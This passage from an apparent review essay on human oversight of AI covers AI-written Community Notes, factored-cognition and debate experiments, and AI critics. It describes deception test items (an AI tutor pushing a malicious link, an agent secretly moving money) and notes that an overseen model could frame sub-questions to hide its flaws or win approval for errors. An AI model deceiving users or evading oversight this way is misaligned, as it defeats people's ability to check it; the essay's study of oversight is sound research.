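Community Notes, on the social network X, is much larger than any of these experiments. Volunteers write short, sourced corrections to posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows the note to everyone only if it passes this rating. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to write notes, which are labeled so that raters know, but people still rate them.

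In the pilot version, X chose the notes with the most helpful ratings. Mohammadi et al. (2026) explain that this favoured partisans, who tended to approve notes from their own side. X replaced the count with a "bridging" rule, which looks for agreement among people who usually disagree. A program fits a formula to all the ratings:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

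The program works out each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings, and in practice this viewpoint corresponds closely to political left and right. Suppose 90 raters are on the left and ten are on the right. A note that everyone on the left approves and everyone on the right rejects gets 90 votes, but the formula attributes the split to slant and scores the note's helpfulness at about 0.5. A note that 80 per cent of each side approve gets only 80 votes but scores about 0.8. A partisan majority therefore cannot get a note shown by numbers alone. The program also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings, so a note needs about ten ratings before X will show it.

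The rule tests for agreement rather than accuracy. One outside study, cited in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), found that 97 per cent of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. But the rule can block accurate notes. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes false claims that officials had rigged the count in a Los Angeles mayoral election. Fact-checkers, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the claims, and both people and AI systems proposed notes, but none won enough agreement to appear.

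### How AI-written notes have fared

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers the first seven months of AI-written notes on X, up to March 2026. X showed 18.0 per cent of AI-written notes and 8.9 per cent of human ones. Among notes that raters had clearly accepted or rejected, 88.8 per cent of the AI notes were accepted, compared with 68.5 per cent of the human notes. The most common complaint about unsuccessful AI notes was that the post didn't need a note. In one case, an AI correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke.

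These figures probably exaggerate the AI systems' advantage, because the systems could write only about posts that users had already flagged, while people could write about any post. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. This time X showed 13 per cent of the AI notes and 18 per cent of the human ones, but the AI notes had usually arrived later and received fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes did slightly better, with an average helpfulness of 0.21, compared with 0.18 for the human notes. On a rating scale from 0 to 1, the AI notes' advantage was about 0.10 among politically neutral raters and about 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

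AI systems soon wrote most of the notes the public saw. Indicator, an online publication, found that eight AI accounts had written 50.3 per cent of visible notes in early May 2026, and wrote that power was passing to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. In October, DiResta (2026) reported in *Briefing* that X itself ran six accounts, using its Community Writer software, that had written 55 per cent of the notes shown in September. About 9 per cent of these accounts' notes succeeded, a rate no better than that of other leading AI writers, but X had the resources to produce far more of them.

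Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X's parent company, report that they trained one of the Community Writer's models on notes that raters had found helpful. Another model predicts whether raters will like a draft, and the software can withdraw a published note after as few as three ratings if it seems likely to fail. This saves raters' time. In June 2026, the software produced 52 per cent of the successful notes while using 22 per cent of the ratings. But training an AI to win raters' approval also rewards any error that raters tend to miss, and these figures measure only approval.

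### How many people do the rating

X reported about 1.3 million contributors in November 2025, according to ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025). However, the numbers of ratings and active raters had been roughly flat for two years. The number of notes shown each day has since risen by 86 per cent with the help of AI writers. In R Street Institute's data, AI notes need about 304 ratings for each success, compared with 908 for human notes. This eases the shortage of ratings, but 88 per cent of all notes still lacked enough ratings for a decision in October 2026.

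A small group does much of the rating, as in the science games. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) found that the most active 1 per cent of raters gave 23.1 per cent of the ratings, and the top 10 per cent gave 61.5 per cent. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reran X's published program with different sets of raters and found that a few dozen very active people often determined whether a note appeared. They were also more politically polarised than other contributors.

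Raters also avoid difficult work. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that volunteers wrote as many notes on posts that were hard to fact-check as on easier ones, but those notes received fewer ratings. "Helpful" ratings fell while "unhelpful" ratings did not change significantly, so people seemed to be skipping these notes rather than rejecting them. This is a bad sign for AI oversight, where the outputs that most need checking may be the hardest to check.

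The incentives may also be a problem. Contributors must earn a minimum score before they can write notes, and they gain points when their ratings match a note's final status. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) warns that this may encourage people to go along with the expected majority. A rater who spots a mistake that everyone else has missed would lose points.

Contributors can see a bad draft note even when the rule keeps it from the public. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed note that wrongly said a video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. The note never passed, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

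### What checked the crowd

| Project | What people did | What served as the check | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | Wrote explanations of neurons | A language model's predictions, compared with real activations | Crude explanations that suited the scoring model |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | Marked what pictures contained | Other workers' answers and an AI's guess | Mistakes that workers and the AI shared |
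| Mandel and colleagues | Judged hints and wrote rules | One researcher's judgement of a sample | Errors the researcher shared |
| Community Notes | Rated notes | Agreement between raters who usually disagree | Mistakes that both sides accepted |

In the picture and hint experiments, the researchers could estimate how often people were wrong because they had reference answers from outside the crowd. These were existing labels for the pictures in the small trial and the first author's judgements for the hints. Neuronpedia's score and X's bridging rule can process far more contributions than one researcher could, but their results don't show how often they are wrong. X could estimate its rule's error rate by having specialists fact-check a random sample of Community Notes, including some that never appeared.

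## Can a hard judgement be split among people who each see only a part?

The workers who evaluated neuron explanations only had to answer easy questions about photographs. *Factored cognition* is the hypothesis that hard thinking in general can be split into similarly simple pieces and shared among people who each see only a small part. If it is true, untrained players could check a long AI-written argument that none of them could follow as a whole. Experiments with people have given the hypothesis weak support. Splitting has helped with questions that require looking up separate facts, but has failed badly when the answer depended on seeing the whole.

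### Why AI researchers want to split up thinking

Factored cognition requires each piece of a problem to be self-contained. Someone should be able to solve one piece of a physics problem without seeing the whole problem, or even knowing that it is about physics. Ordinary teams also divide their work, but their members usually know what the project is.

The hypothesis became important in AI safety through *iterated amplification*, a proposal by Paul Christiano and colleagues (2018). It starts with a person, or an AI trained to imitate one, who can reliably answer only simple questions. Given a harder question, they split it up, pass the parts to copies of the AI and combine the answers. Developers then train a new AI to give the combined answer directly, and repeat the process with that AI. If every question splits in two, 10 rounds draw on about a thousand small pieces of thinking (2^10 =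 1,024) and 20 rounds on about a million. Ideally, each piece stays simple enough for a person to check. But extra copies don't help with a question that can't be split.

Ought, which LessWrong's *Ought* page describes as a non-profit focused on factored cognition, ran the best-known experiments on the idea. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) argues for training AI on its reasoning steps rather than on results. Results may come too late to be useful, as when a prediction about a vaccine takes 30 years to check. An AI trained on results may also learn to make them look better than they are. Reasoning steps can be checked sooner. For example, a person deciding whether to take iron supplements could ask whether each study was a randomised trial, whether its participants were similar to them and whether it had serious flaws. Someone could check each answer without learning whether the supplements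 worked.

### One argument, three judges

Suppose an AI has read a film review and claims that the reviewer would recommend the film for small children. Someone who has read the review could set out the argument as a tree, and someone else could add the quotes that count most strongly against each step. In this invented example, the tree has two levels:

```
Root claim: The reviewer would recommend the film for small children.
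|
|-- Subclaim A: The reviewer thinks the film is good.
|      Quote:    "I laughed from start to finish."
|      Rebuttal: "The last song is a little long."
|
|-- Subclaim B: The reviewer thinks it would not frighten a small child.
       Quote:    "The villain is a goose."
       Rebuttal: "My daughter slept with the light on for a week."
```

Three people would then judge one step each:

| Judge | What they see | What they decide |
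|---|---|---|
| 1 | The root claim and both subclaims, but not the quotes supporting them | If A and B are true, is the root claim likely to be true? |
| 2 | Subclaim A with its quote and rebuttal | Is A likely to be true? |
| 3 | Subclaim B with its quote and rebuttal | Is B likely to be true? |

Judge 3 would probably reject subclaim B. The whole argument would then fail, even though the other two judges found nothing wrong and nobody had read the review. But this works only because someone found the right rebuttal. Without the quote about the daughter, judge 3 would probably have accepted the goose as good evidence.

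### Ten minutes each

An early experiment tested whether people could solve problems this way. Ben Goldhaber ran it in late 2018 with advice from Ought, and 103 programmers volunteered. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing a short program and that the site checks automatically. One is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The players worked in a relay, in which each received the previous players' notes and code, worked for ten minutes and passed everything on.

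The players started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, while one player working alone would have needed about 20 to 90 minutes. These figures suggest that the relay was very inefficient, but the comparison is rough because the players spread their time unevenly, only 25 of the problems had more than five players, and nobody tried the same problems alone. The organisers concluded only that the relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players.

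On one problem, 41 people took a turn, but a mistake in a single line of code remained at the end. Finding it required understanding the whole program, which was hard to do in ten minutes. One player later recalled opening ten pages of notes and spending the entire turn reading. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. That step could be done without understanding the larger problem, as factored cognition requires, but someone first had to understand the problem well enough to identify the step.

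### Judging arguments about film reviews

Oversight requires people to judge work rather than produce it, and in 2019 Ought switched its experiments to judging. In a test it published in January 2020, a staff member read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The same person then built a tree of steps to support the claim, whether or not it was true, and a second staff member chose the rebuttal quotes. At least four participants judged each step, estimating how likely it was to be valid from 0 to 100 per cent. If they rejected any step, the whole claim counted as rejected.

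The researchers collected 2,722 judgements and compared these trees with two simpler versions. In one, participants saw only the claim. In the other, they saw the claim with a few quotes but no subclaims.

| What participants saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
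| One step of a two-level tree | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

People who saw the claim alone were guessing, with a median estimate of 50 per cent for both true and false claims. They score 55 per cent in the table because the researchers chose the cut-offs for accepting a claim after seeing the data. The fair comparison is therefore between 69 and 55 per cent, a real but modest improvement. The two-level trees accepted only one false claim but also rejected most of the true ones.

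It is also unclear whether the subclaims helped, because the difference between 65 and 69 per cent is about two claims, and some participants in the two-level version saw more text.

The result depended heavily on how the researchers combined the estimates. Accuracy was 69 per cent when they rejected a step if almost the lowest estimate for it was below 23 per cent, which gave the most sceptical participant something close to a veto. It fell to 55 per cent when they instead accepted a step only if its median estimate was at least 75 per cent. Participants disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and the average estimate was above 50 per cent for most steps whose claims were false.

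Some mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which was fairly clear from the full review (it mentioned, for instance, that one was a college graduate) but not from any short quote. Everyone who judged this step saw the same misleading words, so asking more people would not have helped much.

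In other cases, the evidence was missing and nobody noticed. In one argument, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about its artistic approach to history, not its politics. Rebuttals could contain only quotes, so the person writing them couldn't point out the gap. The researchers found that unnoticed gaps like this contributed to eight of the nine false claims that participants accepted at a typical cut-off.

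Ought's staff had also chosen claims that suited two-level trees, so other claims might have been harder to judge. The researchers hoped to improve the results with bigger trees, clearer instructions and rebuttals that could include a new claim instead of only quotes from the review.

### Why Ought moved on

Ought did not publish a larger version of the test. The researcher Wei Dai, in a comment on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, called the results inconclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had discussed. By then, Ought had moved to forecasting tools and then to Elicit, an AI assistant for reading scientific papers.

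Elicit kept the idea of splitting but gave the small steps to language models. To find out whether a study was double-blind, for example, it could check each paragraph for mention of a placebo. Ought's staff explained in 2022 that a product gave them faster feedback and users who cared about good reasoning. This was a sensible choice, because language models can answer thousands of small questions that would bore people, but it left open whether people who each see only a part can make a hard judgement together.

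Ought also acknowledged that splitting had a poor record in AI. Early vision and language programs had separate parts that people could understand. Systems trained as a whole to get good results worked much better, so they replaced these programs.

### How errors add up

Even careful judges can make a long argument fail. Suppose an argument has 20 sound steps, one person judges each, and each person wrongly rejects a sound step 5 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that the whole argument passes is:

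0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

So nearly two-thirds of perfectly good arguments would fail. Now suppose three people judge each step and the majority decides. A sound step fails only if at least two of the three are wrong:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

The argument now passes with probability 0.993^20, or about 86 per cent, at the cost of 60 judgements instead of 20.

The error rate seems to have been much higher among Ought's participants, who accepted 42 per cent of true claims in trees with an average of 4.2 steps. Independent judges would get this result if they rejected about 19 per cent of the steps. At that rate, a true claim with 20 steps would pass less than 2 per cent of the time. This estimate is rough because the people who built the trees also made mistakes, so participants were right to reject some steps.

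Asking for second opinions only on steps that the first judge rejects would take fewer judgements. With a 5 per cent error rate, a sound 20-step argument would need about 22 judgements on average and would pass 91 per cent of the time. But if the first judge accepts a bad step, nobody looks at it again. Debate, in which AIs argue about an answer, is another way to choose which step a person should check.

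Voting helps much less if people make the same mistakes. Suppose that half of the 5 per cent error rate comes from confusing steps that everyone gets wrong, and the rest from independent slips:

| Judges per step | Sound argument passes if all errors are independent | Sound argument passes if half the errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 86% | 58% |
| 5 | 98% | 60% |

If the judges share half their errors, even a thousand per step could not raise the pass rate above about 60 per cent. To raise it further, someone would have to rewrite the confusing steps.

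Shared errors are more dangerous when the argument is wrong. If each person has a 30 per cent chance of accepting a bad step, a majority of three independent judges will accept it only 22 per cent of the time. But if each person has a 60 per cent chance, a majority of three will accept it 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of 25 will accept it 85 per cent of the time. An AI trained to persuade people would probably produce bad steps that most people accept.

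Errors that cluster in the same arguments do less damage than independent ones. If 5 per cent of sound arguments are so badly written that people reject every step, and people make no mistakes about the rest, then 95 per cent of sound arguments pass, compared with 36 per cent when errors are independent. An organiser therefore needs to know which mistakes occur together as well as how often people make them.

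### When an AI does the splitting

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test in which an AI split the questions. The test examined whether people and an AI could achieve *complementarity*, meaning that the two together judge better than either alone. The dataset has 1,886 items from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, reasoning puzzles, fact-checking, long reading and deception. In the deception items, people read a record of an AI at work and decided whether its behaviour was suspicious.

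The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The 420 paid participants who answered the same questions had experience of checking AI outputs but were not recruited as subject experts. On the 952 items in the main test, the AI was right 68.9 per cent of the time and the participants' majority vote 49.9 per cent. Using the human answer when the AI seemed unsure raised accuracy to 69.3 per cent, or about four more correct answers. The study was too small to show whether this gain was real.

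People were right on 85 items that the AI got wrong, so always choosing correctly between their answers and the AI's would have scored 77.8 per cent. But the method sent only nine of those items to people, because the AI was usually confident about the others.

The researchers then tried two kinds of help on items where the AI was least confident. In one, 46 people saw the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations. In the other, 59 people worked on items that the AI had split into about nine smaller questions on average. The AI answered all of these, passed the fifth or so that it was unsure about to a person, and then combined the answers into a final one. The table shows how many of the 122 test items each method got right, using majority votes where several people had answered.

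| Type of item | Items | People alone | People shown two AI answers | Split questions | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Long reading | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Very hard exam questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Deception | 17 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

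Overall, splitting the questions did worse than people did on their own. It worked best on fact-checking, where a question might ask for a politician who took up a post in the same year as two other events. A person could look up each event separately, and the AI could put the dates together. This result is the most favourable to factored cognition, but the gain over people on their own was only two items.

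We can learn little about people from the gain on long reading, because the AI passed only 0.5 per cent of the smaller questions about these texts to a person. It answered the rest itself and scored the same as it had alone.

The science questions required people to combine several kinds of expert knowledge. Sometimes the AI answered every smaller question confidently but wrongly, so it never asked for help. In some logic puzzles, it carefully translated each statement into symbols but left out the step of solving the puzzle.

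### How the parts lost the question

In one deception item, an AI tutor was helping someone with their garden while trying to get them to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten questions about gardening, including weeds, ground cover and how to keep cats away. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so a participant could have answered all ten correctly without helping to catch it.

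In another item, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 questions about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered them all confidently and passed none to a person. In items where an assistant promoted a false claim, GPT-5-mini checked the claim, but its questions still didn't cover whether the assistant was being deceptive.

Seventeen items is a small sample, but someone answering these yes-or-no questions by coin toss would have only a one in 131,072 chance of scoring zero. The final answers were probably often about the gardening or the spreadsheet rather than the AI's behaviour. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the AI to ask whether each part of a conversation fits the assistant's stated goal, or showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. They have not reported testing either idea.

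This failure matters because people had the most to add on deception. Deception items made up 19 per cent of the main test but a third of the items that only people got right. In the tutoring conversations, people noticed social manipulation, such as an assistant steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed technical threats such as suspicious links. On deception, the AI was also about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence was no guide to when it needed help.

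Showing people the AI's answers had a different weakness, *over-reliance*, which means accepting an AI's suggestion when it is wrong. People followed the AI 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. Showing the answers still produced the highest total in the table, but only one item more than the AI alone.

GPT-5-mini is well behind the best models of late 2026, which might split questions more sensibly. But a better model would still control what people can notice by choosing the questions, and if it had something to hide, it could choose questions that wouldn't reveal it.

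### Specialists who only rule things out

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* divides the work by field of knowledge instead of splitting the question. A heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient, but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. The method uses multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to a different field. For each question, the organiser picks one specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in their field. A yes identifies the correct answer, and a no rules out one option.

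With enough ruled-out options, an organiser can estimate how often an AI is right without knowing the answers. Suppose there are K options and the AI's accuracy is A. A correct answer never matches a ruled-out option. A wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(K − 1), because the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of the wrong options. If r is the share of the AI's answers that match a ruled-out option, then:

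r = (1 − A) / (K − 1), so A = 1 − (K − 1) × r

For example, if each question has four options and the AI chooses a ruled-out option on 10 of 100 questions, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70 per cent.

This estimate is less precise than one based on known answers. In this example, matching the precision of 100 known answers would take about 390 ruled-out options. In one of the paper's tests, an AI sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries and was right about 20 per cent of the time. There, the organiser would need about 71 ruled-out options for each known answer. Specialists' mistakes also matter more when there are many options. With 16 options, an error of one percentage point in r changes the estimated accuracy by 15 points.

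On a set of medical exam questions, the estimate based on ruled-out options was 90.6 per cent, close to the 92.7 per cent calculated from all the correct answers. The researchers also used such estimates to choose between designs for AI systems, and the chosen designs outperformed several standard ones. No specialists took part in any of these tests. The researchers generated the judgements from answer keys instead, so the results show that the mathematics works but don't show whether real specialists know the limits of their fields.

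The researchers point out that their method does not split up the task. Each specialist sees the whole question, so the question can't disappear as it did in the gardening example. The method is much less useful for untrained players, who have no field in which they can confidently rule answers out. The method also estimates how often an AI is right, but doesn't show whether a particular answer is wrong unless a specialist has ruled it out.

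### Do most hard problems resist splitting?

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people are generally bad at splitting up hard problems. He gave the example of a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract. The owner knows what the business needs, and the lawyer knows the law. But an owner who was also an expert in contract law would usually write a better contract, because some needs are apparent only to someone who knows what the law allows. For centuries, businesses have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, but in his view they still have no good general solution.

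Wentworth acknowledged that some work splits well, such as manufacturing on an assembly line, and he was more hopeful about mathematics. He objected that a general method for supervising AI has to split almost every problem, including those that splitting creates. A single part that nobody can divide could ruin the whole result. He called his post an uncharitable rant and said his considered views were kinder.

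An engineer who agreed with him recalled that the best way to fix a problem with a laser was sometimes to change the software. Someone asked only about the laser would never have suggested that.

Several people replied that groups obviously achieve things that individuals can't. Wentworth agreed but said this was beside the point, because factored cognition requires a group to do so without anyone understanding a large part of the problem.

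In another reply, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind pointed out that copies of one AI would have fewer conflicting interests than a company's employees. Developers could also work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each person. Shah had expected the relay to go badly before anyone played it, so its failure did not change his mind. Wei Dai similarly noted that economists blame many of the failings of organisations on conflicting interests. Wentworth replied that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in companies of about 20 people who mostly shared the same goals.

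These replies are reasonable defences of iterated amplification, but they offer little support for using a crowd of players. Players are not copies of one another, so each would have to learn the procedure separately. Many would also leave before learning it, as happened in the science games.

A better defence of using crowds is that judging an answer may be easier to split up than producing one. A proof checker can check a formal proof one line at a time, however hard the proof was to find. The film-review test shows that ordinary arguments are harder to split, because their steps depend on tone, context and what the writer left out.

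Developers can settle this one problem at a time. They could take AI outputs with known flaws, split them up and have an expert check whether any part still shows the flaw. If none does, recruiting players to judge the parts is pointless. An expert reading the ten gardening questions, for example, would have quickly seen that none of them showed the flaw.

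## Does it help untrained judges if AIs argue or criticise?

In the gardening example, an AI split up a question and lost the part that would have revealed the problem. A second AI with a reason to find that part might have pointed it out. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which has won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to get safe advice from highly capable AI. People without knowledge of a subject have often judged better after a debate, but researchers had trained or selected the judges who scored highest.

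### How a debate narrows a question

Suppose an AI supports its answer with five claims, supports each of those with five more, and so on for six levels. The argument then has 5^6, or 15,625, end points. Under factored cognition, people would have to check them all. In a debate, the opponent picks the weakest claim it can find at each level, so after six choices the judge has only one end point to check.

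Irving and his co-authors give the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims there are 78,499 primes below a million, one too many. The opponent asks how many are in each half of the range. The two answers must add up to 78,499, so at least one of them is wrong, and the opponent picks that half and repeats the question. After about 20 halvings, one number is left, and the debaters disagree only about whether it is prime. The judge has to check only some simple sums and that one number, instead of a million numbers.

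The same paper proves that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time could settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This makes debate attractive for non-experts, because the opponent finds the flaw and the judge only has to recognise it. But in the prime example, the opponent must know the true count for every range. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the original theory let the honest debater do an exponentially large amount of work. It presents versions in which the honest debater needs to do far less, even against an opponent that does much more.

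The experiments with people tested a looser form of debate, in which judges read the whole exchange and chose a side instead of following one line of argument down to a single small claim.

### Early experiments found no benefit

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues recruited 194 Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a short reading test. Each question had two possible answers and was about a science-fiction story of around 5,000 words, too long to read in the 90 seconds the workers had. Some workers saw only the story, some also saw quotes that hired writers had selected for each answer, and some saw the quotes with a written argument for each answer.

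The quotes made the workers more accurate, but adding arguments did not. Accuracy was 63 to 70 per cent with the story alone, 72 to 74 per cent with quotes and 68 to 72 per cent with quotes and arguments, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. In a later survey, almost a quarter of the workers said they had ignored the arguments because they did not trust them.

The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), writers added counter-arguments. The researchers hired 32 judges, kept the better half after a trial and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. These judges were right 72.2 per cent of the time with arguments and counter-arguments and 74.8 per cent with quotes alone, a difference too small to be reliable. In both experiments, judges could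 search the story themselves, so a debate could add less.

### Hiding the story from the judge

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used similar questions but did not let judges see the story at all. Debaters could read it and show the judge short quotes, which the software marked as genuine. The study compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

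With human debaters, judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy. On average, they had seen only 3.5 per cent of the story by the end of a debate. But the 19 participants, who both debated and judged, were 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student with six years' experience of studying Jewish legal reasoning, so they were not ordinary judges.

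When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time with debate and 80 per cent with consultancy. As a dishonest adviser, GPT-4 fooled the judge only 13 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for dishonest people, so debate had fewer mistakes to prevent.

Some of the judges' mistakes seem fixable. In a third of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so nobody had a chance to answer the argument that had just persuaded them. A game could require another round.

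*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the best result with AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model selected the most persuasive. The judges, who again could not see the story, were right 88 per cent of the time with debate, 78 per cent with consultancy and 60 per cent with only the question and the two answers. With debate, they did almost as well as people who could read the story, who scored about 89 per cent on similar questions.

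These judges had also practised a lot. The researchers recruited 30 people through a referral-based platform, trained them and kept 21, who then worked through seven batches of questions over five weeks before the final test. Asking the debaters questions did not make the judges more accurate. This is convenient for a crowd because thousands of people could read the same finished debate.

Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This supports a central hope behind debate, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But they warn that their results depend on verified quotes, because without them a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell.

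### Is it the arguing that helps?

Debate gives judges evidence for both sides and lets them see each side answer the other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) separated these effects in tests with an AI judge. In "double consultancy", the judge read a case for each answer, but the two advisers did not respond to each other.

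| What the AI judge read | Easier questions correct | Harder questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two advisers, separately | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| A debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Hearing both sides accounted for nearly all of debate's advantage over a single adviser (consultancy) on the easier questions, and a little over half on the harder ones. Comparing debate only with consultancy therefore exaggerates the value of the exchange itself. Consultancy is also an unusually weak baseline because its adviser gives wrong answers half the time, and few real AI products do. *Confirmation bias* notes that Sudhir and colleagues (2025) have criticised consultancy as a benchmark.

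### Judges who lack knowledge, not just a document

In real oversight, a judge may be unable to understand even the evidence that the debaters quote. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two small pilots that tested this situation. The judges were five people who could not program but had experience from Khan and colleagues' study. They had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, with help from either AI debaters or a single AI adviser.

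The team dropped the project because the AIs argued so badly for wrong answers. One AI adviser insisted that 14 was less than 5. Judges could reject such claims without understanding the code, so the team learned little from the pilots about how judges would cope with an AI that lied well. The models of late 2026 would probably be much better at this task, so the experiment is worth repeating.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), judges assessed factual claims about COVID-19. The researchers selected 68 judges from 650 candidates on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, so that half held mainstream views and half were sceptical. GPT-4o argued from reference sources, and the judges could ask it questions.

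Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy. Debate helped mainly by protecting correct beliefs. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 per cent of debates and 22.9 per cent of consultancies. Among sceptics, the difference in accuracy between the two methods was too small to be reliable. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports an advantage for debate of 4 to 10 percentage points.

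The most recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to testing an untrained crowd. Its five experiments used 507 people recruited through Prolific. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life, and Claude Opus 4.5 made the arguments. Each person judged only one case, so they had no practice.

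In the main debate experiment, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a statistically significant gain. Consultancy produced no gain (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after). Accuracy before the debate was below the 50 per cent expected from guessing because the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Guessing the second time would also have raised accuracy, to about 50 per cent. The final score was 53 correct answers from 92 people, and guessing would do at least that well about 9 per cent of the time. So debate corrected some false beliefs, but it did not make these people reliable judges. Combining several people's answers, with more weight for confident ones, raised the score to 65.3 per cent.

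Before reading any debate, AI judges did much better than human judges. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was right 85.3 per cent of the time, but this fell to 78.9 per cent after it read the debates. The facts were probably in the models' training data, so this doesn't show that the models would be better judges of something new. But a developer with questions like these would have had little reason to ask the crowd.

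### What the scaling analysis measured

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often oversight would succeed as the gap in ability between overseer and AI grows. They measured the gap in Elo points, which come from chess ratings. A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should win about ten times for each loss. At that gap, they estimated that oversight through debate would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time, compared with 13.5 per cent or less in three other games, including one about finding malicious code.

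All the judges were AI models, so the 51.7 per cent figure does not measure how well people would do. It is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other three games, so the figure is less impressive than it looks beside theirs. It is also a projection from trends fitted to many matches between models, not a count of successes.

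One encouraging trend is that more capable models were better judges but no better at winning debates. This is less reassuring for a human crowd, because people will not improve with each new model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI judges on code and logic tasks. According to Carro and colleagues, it found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

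### AI critics

An AI critic points out flaws, as a debater does, but doesn't defend an answer of its own. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code written by ChatGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in the code and record them to provide a reference answer. Other contractors then reviewed the code, taking about 50 minutes per example.

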